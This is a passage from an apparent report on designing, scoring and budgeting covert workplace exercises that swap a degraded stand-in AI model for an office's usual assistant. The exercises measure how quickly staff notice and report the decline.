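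Random assignment by person works best for a test of judgement, but people who sit together talk, so a handler in the control group may hear about a colleague's bad drafts and report a fault she has never seen. Assigning whole teams reduces this problem but also reduces statistical power. With six teams of ten, there are only 20 ways to choose three teams for the stand-in. Even if every team with the stand-in reported more problems than every control team, the probability of that happening by chance would be 5%.

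A test of the decision process usually works better when the whole office uses the stand-in, so that colleagues who compare answers find the same fault. The control group then has to be another branch that does similar work, ideally one the office doesn't normally consult.

### Starting the fault and recording the response

A sudden start makes timing simple, because everyone's delay is measured from the same minute. A gradual start copies faults such as Anthropic's routing error more closely, and may be harder to notice because each day is only slightly worse than the last. But a gradual start also makes a delay in days hard to interpret. If the share of bad drafts across the office jumps from 2% to 8%, ten days produce 720 extra bad drafts. If it rises in equal daily steps and reaches 8% on the tenth day, the total is 396. Organisers should therefore record both the date of the first report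 and how many extra bad drafts people had received by then.

Both the mammography and the tissue-sample experiments began with a run of correct advice. Vicente and Matute did this so that a bad first impression wouldn't lower people's trust. Office staff have already formed an impression of their assistant, so the baseline period serves the same purpose. The stand-in should not start on a day when the office introduces new software or staff, because people could attribute anything odd to the change.

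The gateway should log which model answered each request, the draft as the handler received it, and the time. The claims system should keep the letter she approved, so that the organisers can see whether she corrected the mistake. Follow-up questions, repeated requests and time spent on each draft are also useful to record. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, people who knew they had a worse AI worked more slowly, so a handler who starts to take longer may have become suspicious without telling anyone. She may also have a difficult claim, and comparing her with the control group helps to distinguish the two explanations.

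Asking people how much they trust the assistant is riskier. Chong and colleagues asked after every puzzle, which was reasonable in a laboratory, but a handler who suddenly received such questions would wonder why. *The Belief Update Gate* adds that people may tire of repeated questions and answer with less thought. One short questionnaire at the end, before anyone reveals the exercise, is enough. It should ask both groups whether the assistant has changed recently and, if so, how and since when. Asking whether it has got worse would suggest the answer.

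Wrong letters must not reach customers. The organisers can hold each letter the handler approves until a checker outside the exercise has compared it with the policy. Because the handler has already decided, the check doesn't affect the measurement, provided that letters in the control group are held equally long. The organisers also need an end date, a limit on the number of serious errors and someone on duty who can restore the reference model immediately.

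### Debriefing

Everyone in both groups should learn what happened as soon as the exercise ends. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study that secretly misled its participants, is a reasonable model. It explained the deception and its purpose in writing, let people withdraw their data, and paid them whether or not they did. In a workplace, the organisers should likewise promise that nobody's result will affect an appraisal. They have to do this months earlier, in the general notice, because staff who fear for their jobs may report everything or hide their mistakes.

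People who learned something false from the stand-in need more than a written explanation. Vicente and Matute switched off their AI after 60 samples and had people classify 25 more alone. Participants who had received no warning still got 24–31% of the affected type wrong. Some claims handlers could likewise keep counting the days until the claim instead of until the customer found the leak. The debriefing should show each handler the wrong drafts she approved, state the correct rule and give her a few new cases to practise on. The office can then check a sample of her letters over the next few weeks.

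### Scoring

A hit is a correct response to the fault, and a false alarm is the same response when there is no fault. Their meaning depends on which outcome the organisers are scoring:

| Outcome | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a wrong answer | A handler corrects or discards a bad draft | A handler discards a correct draft or makes it wrong |
| Suspecting the system | Someone with the stand-in writes at the end that the assistant got worse | Someone in the control group writes the same |
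| Reporting | Someone with the stand-in reports a decline | Someone in the control group reports a decline |

If 12 of 30 people with the stand-in report a decline, the hit rate is 40%. If 3 of 30 in the control group do so, the false-alarm rate is 10%. With groups of this size, the exercise can detect only fairly large differences. Ten reports against three would be unlikely by chance (p = 2.9% in a one-sided Fisher's exact test), but with nine against three, p would be slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

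False alarms matter because a person can catch every wrong answer by rejecting everything. Liu also reanalysed a study in which 244 people judged works of art, saw advice and then gave a final answer. On the five items with wrong advice, their share of correct answers fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. But those who did best on these five items tended to do worse on the 19 items with correct advice. In a similar dermatology study with 223 participants, wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers less, from 51.0% to 43.9%. But when participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only about 10% of the time. An office that scores only the mistakes caught could reward people who ignore the assistant.

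The time to first report is easy to misread. If four of the sixty handlers complain in a normal week, a group of thirty will produce about two complaints a week, so there is an 86% chance of at least one in the first week of the exercise even if nobody has noticed anything. Timing should stop only when somebody describes a decline or gives an example that came from the stand-in. The calculation must also include people who never report. If 18 of the 30 have said nothing after ten days, the median time is more than ten days, however quickly the other 12 reported.

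Time to decision runs from the start of the fault until somebody with authority restricts the assistant, changes the model or decides to keep using it. The organisers should record when each person learns of the problem. Suppose the first report comes on day 2, the responsible manager hears about it on day 4, a technician confirms the loss on day 8 and the manager switches off the assistant on day 9. Training handlers to notice the fault sooner could save at most two of those nine days.

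Liu's formula for retained performance measures how well people kept working while the AI was bad:

FR = 1 − (1 / K) × Σ max(0, 1 − qₖ / q₀)

Here q₀ is performance before the fault, qₖ is performance in period k after it starts, and K is the number of equal periods. The part after Σ is the share of normal performance lost in each period, and a period above the baseline counts as no loss. The chess players' performance was 0.696 before the change, then 0.208 and 0.328 in the two periods after it. The losses were 1 − 0.208 / 0.696 = 0.701 and 1 − 0.328 / 0.696 = 0.529, averaging 0.615, so FR was 0.385, meaning the players kept an average of 38.5% of their earlier performance.

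The score depends heavily on what the organisers count as performance. If 99% of the letters that handlers approve are normally correct, and the figure falls to 95% in the first week of the exercise and 96% in the second, FR is 0.965. That looks like almost no loss, though the number of bad letters has risen four- or fivefold. The office would learn more about handlers' judgement by applying the formula to the share of bad drafts they catch. Random variation also lowers the score, because weeks below the normal level reduce it and weeks above that level earn no extra credit. The control group will therefore usually score a little below 1 as well, so the organisers should report the difference between the groups.

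Liu recommends publishing the score together with the type of performance, the baseline, the fault, the length of the observation period and measures of how people used the AI. Performance with correct advice should be included too. Without these details, FRs of 0.8 from two offices can't be compared.

### How long one person needs to notice

Even a perfect observer can need a long time to distinguish a small loss from bad luck. Suppose someone on a busy help desk reads 30 AI answers a day and recognises every error. Normally 5% of the answers are wrong. A fault then raises the error rate to 15% on 16% of the traffic. If the faulty answers are spread evenly over all users, her personal error rate becomes

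0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 15% = 6.6%

She used to see 1.5 errors a day and now sees about 2. To tell these rates apart with 90% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about 63 days. In that time she reads 1,890 answers, of which about 95 would normally be wrong, compared with about 125 with the fault. She would conclude that something had changed if she counted at least 111 errors. After ten working days, she would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change.

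Now suppose the same 16% of users get all the faulty traffic, as with perfectly sticky routing. An affected person's error rate triples from 5% to 15%, and she needs only about 77 answers, or two and a half days, to notice. Eight or more errors among the 77 would be enough. Everyone else sees no change. The average loss across the help desk is the same as in the previous case, but an affected person notices about 25 times sooner.

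| How the faulty answers are distributed | Error rate for an affected person | Days needed if she sees every error | Days needed if she sees half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all users | 6.6% | 63 | About 125 |
| All to the same 16% of users | 15% | 2.5 | About 5 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that she knows her normal error rate exactly, keeps a count and does nothing else with the information. Real people don't work like this, but they may react sooner to one outrageous mistake than to any number of ordinary ones. An exercise shows what people do with the evidence in the answers, which the calculation only measures. If a two-week exercise spreads a small fault evenly and nobody reports it, the staff may have done nothing wrong.

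### What pooling reports changes

A help desk of sixty people reads 1,800 answers a day. If everyone marks each error they find and somebody adds up the marks, the desk collects the 1,890 answers needed in just over a day, whereas one person would need 63 days. After the swap, the total rises from about 90 errors a day to about 119. This method works even if nobody suspects a change, because it only requires people to mark and count errors.

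Pooling helps much less if people report only some of the errors they see. If they mark one error in ten, the desk normally gets about 9 reports a day, and the fault raises this to about 12. Detecting that rise takes about eleven working days. A button beside each answer that takes a second to press could therefore speed up detection more than a course on spotting mistakes. The share of errors that people mark also has to stay about the same. If they get tired of the button during a bad week, the total may not rise at all.

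When the same ten people get all the faulty answers, the total number of errors still reveals the loss after about a day, but it can hide where the problem is. Listing errors by person can help locate it. After two and a half days, about nine of the ten affected people would have at least eight errors each, as would about two of the fifty unaffected people by chance. If the nine share a server or a type of request, a technician can check that first.

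Anyone who watches such a total every day needs a stricter limit than 5%. Over 20 working days without a fault, a 5% limit would have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With a limit of 0.4%, only one check in 250 would raise a false alarm, and the help desk would still detect the evenly spread fault in less than two days. Pooling also works less well when the errors are not independent. If forty people ask about the same new regulation and get the same wrong answer, that is much weaker evidence of a general decline than forty unrelated mistakes.

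After the exercise, the organisers can use the log to find the earliest day the pooled reports would have revealed the fault. If that was day 2 and the office reached a decision on day 9, the evidence was available a week before the decision. If the pooled reports would never have revealed the fault, the organisers need to check how many errors people recognised and how many of those they reported.

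## What a stand-in costs to build and validate

In the three budgets below, renting a degraded model for the claims office for ten working days costs between $10 and $230, less than one handler's wages for a day. Nearly all of the money pays the people who set up the swap and mark the drafts, so the totals depend far more on assumptions about their time than on rental prices.

### Assumptions and prices

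The budgets assume that the whole office uses the stand-in for ten working days and receives 12,000 drafts, while another branch serves as the control group. Each draft uses 5,000 tokens of input, for the letter and the policy, and 1,000 tokens of output. An engineer costs $100 an hour and an experienced handler $50, including overheads, and a handler marks a draft in three minutes. The office already has a gateway, and an engineer needs 24 hours to set up the routing and match speed and format. These wages and working times are guesses for each organisation to replace with its own figures. Model and hardware prices come from providers' pages in November and early December 2026.

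In the sibling budget, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 stands in for Claude Opus 5.5, the assistant's usual model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Haiku at $0.10 and $0.50. At these prices, an Opus draft costs 4 cents and a Haiku draft costs a tenth of a cent. Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, which would matter to an office that loads whole claim files. An older version can cost more than the current one. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 for input and $75 for output, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40.

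The budget for the quantized model assumes that the assistant normally runs on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 chip. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists an H100 from $2.89 an hour, so 80 working hours cost $231. Ready-made 4-bit versions are free to download but usually perform too well for an exercise, so the engineers make six harsher versions, with 3-bit weights or missing layers, and narrow them down with automatic tests. Assuming four hours of chip time per version, this takes 24 chip-hours ($69) and 40 more hours of an engineer's time.

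The fine-tuned model starts from the same Qwen model and is trained to misread the leak clause. Its 5,000 training examples consist of 800 corrupted drafts, 800 correct ones and 3,400 ordinary office requests. Each example is 6,000 tokens long and is used three times, so one training run processes 90 million tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a price of $4.103 per million tokens for this model, or $369 a run, and the budget allows for five runs. The same run would cost $66 on GPT-OSS-120B and $2,880 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

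Renting the hardware directly could be cheaper. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a run on the Qwen model needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about ten hours, which would cost $44 at Runpod's price for its faster H100. Over five runs the office would save about $1,600, equal to the cost of 16 hours of work by the engineer who would have to set it up.

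| | Smaller sibling | Quantized model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building: people | $2,400 | $6,400 | $12,400 |
| Building: computing | $0 | $70 | $1,850 |
| Hosting for ten days | $10 | $230 | $230 |
| Checking letters before they go out | $6,000 | $6,000 | $1,250 |
| Validation: people | $5,900 | $5,900 | $3,400 |
| Validation: computing | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$14,350** | **$18,620** | **$19,150** |
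| Redoing the work for a new shared model | $6,740 | $7,990 | $9,270 |

The fine-tuned model's building costs include 80 extra engineering hours and 40 hours for a handler to check the corrupted drafts.

The sibling and the quantized model each need a test on 1,000 letters, enough to measure a 6-point loss to within 2 points. Marking both models' drafts, 2,000 in all, takes 100 hours. Three experts also spend 18 hours in total sorting 120 real and engineered errors. For the fine-tuned model, a program counts the misread leak letters, so people mark only 400 ordinary letters from each model and 200 replies to letters chosen to provoke wider misbehaviour. Four hundred letters are enough to measure a side effect to within 2 points if both models normally get about 2 in 100 wrong.

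Checking outgoing letters could easily become the largest item. Reading all 12,000 approved letters would take a checker 600 hours and cost $30,000. To avoid this, the gateway can keep running the reference model in the background, at its usual cost, and send the checker only the letters whose two drafts differ in substance. The table assumes 2,400 of these. With the fine-tuned model, a program can compare the dates with the handler's decision, and the checker reads a sample of 500 other letters.

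### Whether validation costs more than building

Validating the sibling costs about two and a half times as much as building it. Validating the quantized model costs slightly less than building it, and validating the fine-tuned model costs a quarter as much as building it. These ratios depend on how long it takes to mark a draft. If everything else stays the same, validation costs more than building once marking takes more than 53 seconds per draft for the sibling, 3.3 minutes for the quantized model and 16 minutes for the fine-tuned one.

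Some professions are far above those limits. If a law firm's partners cost $200 an hour and need 15 minutes to check a draft, marking 2,000 drafts would cost $100,000. Token prices hardly matter by comparison. Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December when a promotion ended, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, but doubling every token price would add only about $50 to the sibling budget.

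The required precision affects the cost almost as much. Measuring the loss to within 1 point takes 3,700 letters and $18,500 of marking, while meeting Gaikwad's tolerance of a tenth takes 10,300 letters and $51,500 of marking. Model use for the larger test would still cost only about $420, or half that with Anthropic's discount for requests that can wait.

### Marking fewer drafts

Organisers can cut the marking sharply, because the McNemar test uses only the letters on which exactly one of the two models is right. Its power depends on δ × √(N / f), where δ is the loss in accuracy, N is the number of letters and f is the flip rate, the share of letters on which exactly one model is right. With 1,000 letters, a 6-point loss and a 10% flip rate, this is 0.06 × √(1,000 / 0.10) = 6. If the organisers keep only the 100 flipped letters, the loss becomes 60 points and the flip rate 100%, so the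 value is still 0.60 × √(100 / 1) = 6. Kübler and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

Nobody knows in advance which 100 letters those are, but a program can rule out most of the others. If both drafts reach the same decision under the same clause for the same amount, they are either both right or both wrong on those points, and nobody has to mark them. If the drafts differ on 200 of the 1,000 letters, marking takes 20 hours instead of 100. Validating the sibling then costs $1,940, which is less than building it. The comparison doesn't count mistakes that both models make, so the organisers still need the normal error rate from the baseline period. It also misses faults of tone or explanation.

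Dropping test items that never flip, which nearly halved one of Kübler and colleagues' benchmarks, is much harder to make worthwhile. Finding those items took ten runs, or 120,320 answers, and dropping them saves 5,225 answers in each later test, so it takes about 23 candidates to make up for the initial runs. An engineer who removes each of a model's 28 layers in turn would have 28 candidates, just enough to make the screening worthwhile if scoring is automatic. An office that marks by hand would need 500 hours to screen 1,000 letters this way.

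Sending fewer requests to a worse model also reduces the amount of marking. Suppose the stand-in answers a third of the requests and gets 20 drafts in 100 wrong. If its measured loss is off by 6 points, the office's average is off by only 2, so marking about 200 letters gives the precision that would otherwise take nearly 1,000. But those 200 would include only about 40 bad drafts. Organisers who want 100 bad drafts to compare with the failure profile need to mark about 500 letters from the stand-in.

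### What a closed model rules out

Outsiders can't alter a closed model's weights. Unless the provider helps, they have to use a sibling model, an older version, the same model with worse settings, or an open-weight imitation.

Fine-tuning is still possible for some closed models. OpenAI is closing its service, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can train Gemini 3.5 Flash and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The service keeps intermediate copies and lets customers lower the learning rate, both of which can help limit bad behaviour outside the chosen task. Running a tuned model costs the same as running the original if the customer accepts processing anywhere in the world, but one and a half times as much if processing must stay in a fixed region, as it would for an insurer that has to keep its data in one country. An office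 that normally uses Gemini 4 would still have to use an older, smaller model as its stand-in.

Organisers build an open-weight imitation by training an open model on the closed model's answers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes this method, called distillation, for models such as Llama 3.1. The office already has thousands of drafts in its logs, so one training run would again cost a few hundred dollars. The harder parts are getting the provider's permission and removing the giveaways. The organisers would also have to validate the imitation twice, to show that its healthy version resembles the shared model and that its degraded version is worse by the right amount.

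A provider could quantize its model or bring back an old server bug for one customer's traffic, but none of the price lists cited here includes such a service, so the customer would have to negotiate it. A large bank or a regulator might succeed, but a customer with sixty claims handlers is unlikely to have much influence.

Safeguards on some closed models can also distort the comparison. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. A hospital laboratory that tested a stand-in against Fable might therefore find a misleadingly small difference on questions related to its own work. Organisers should record which model answered each test item and leave out those answered by a different model from the one being tested.

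### Upkeep

A new shared model can make a validated stand-in useless, because the size of the loss and the differences in style may change. The last row of the budget assumes that the organisers repeat the whole validation. They also spend 8 hours matching a new sibling, 20 hours quantizing the new model, or 40 hours and five training runs on fine-tuning it. If the stand-in and the test letters stay the same, the stand-in's old marks remain valid, and only the new reference model's 1,000 drafts need marking.

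Providers' schedules for retiring models limit how long an office can avoid this. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. It sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown, which could keep an old stand-in available.

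Hosted services retire open-weight models too. In June 2026 Thinking Machines retired several Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 3.3 70B. A LoRA add-on works only with the model it was trained on, so organisers should keep their own copy of that model. Storing 54 gigabytes with Runpod costs about $45 a year. Updating a stand-in every time the shared model changes makes little sense, and an office that runs one exercise a year can validate its stand-in shortly before the exercise.

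### Sharing a stand-in across a sector

Sharing a stand-in saves the most when it is expensive to build. If ten insurers each built the fine-tuned model, they would spend $191,500 in total. If they built it once for $11,850, but each set up its own gateway, hosted the model, tested it on its own letters and checked what went out, the total would be about $85,000. Building the smaller sibling together saves nothing, because every company has to do the gateway work itself. Validating it once for all ten would save up to $53,000, but only if one company's letters are a fair test for the others. Even the leak clause may not transfer, since another insurer may allow 30 days instead of 14.

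With a common stand-in, the companies can also compare results and hold the exercise on the same day. A same-day exercise would be closer to a real failure of a shared model, and it could show whether the companies tell one another about odd answers, which no company can test alone.

A shared stand-in risks training the whole sector to spot the same artificial fault. Handlers change jobs and talk to friends at other insurers, so after two years "check the dates on leaks" would be common knowledge. Handlers would find the fault faster, and managers could easily mistake this for a better ability to notice any bad model. Software suppliers might tune their monitors to the stand-in too. If one document got out, it could spoil ten exercises, and ten companies would hold copies of a model that nobody should use for real work.

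The insurers could instead build three stand-ins with different faults, assign them at random and replace one each year. With three fine-tuned models, the first year would cost about $109,000, still 43% less than ten separate projects. Alternatively, they could share the test letters, marking guide and gateway settings while each company chooses its own fault and keeps it secret, which would save less but keep the fault a surprise.

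### Cheaper exercises

Planted answers need no model and no measurement of the error rate. Writing one mistake for each of the sixty handlers, at ten minutes apiece, costs $500 plus the gateway work. Planting answers saves less when the exercise has to copy a general loss of quality. Raising bad drafts from 2 to 8 in 100 for ten days takes 720 mistakes, which cost $6,000 to write. A model can add mistakes to correct drafts for about $30, but a handler still needs 36 hours to check them, which costs $1,800. With planted answers, the office also loses realistic replies to follow-up questions, and handwritten mistakes may be too subtle.

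Replaying transcripts avoids the problem of resemblance because the errors are exactly those the failing model made. The organisers take saved requests and answers from a real incident, remove the names, mix good drafts with bad ones and ask handlers to review them. Preparing 40 drafts takes a few hours. The larger cost is the handlers' time, since they are reviewing letters that went out long ago. Having all sixty handlers review 40 drafts each takes 120 hours and costs $6,000, while a group of twenty costs $2,000.

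An office can replay a real loss of quality only if it has had one, kept the logs, and has the right to reuse customers' letters. In a replay, a handler can't ask the assistant whether it is sure, or try again and get a different answer. She also knows she is being tested, and she reads in two hours what would have reached her over several days among other work. The exercise doesn't show whether she would have suspected the system or whether her team leader would have passed on a complaint.

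This can still be sensible to do before paying for a swap. If handlers miss half the mistakes when they are looking for them, they will probably miss at least as many in their normal work, and the office can start improving its checks straight away.
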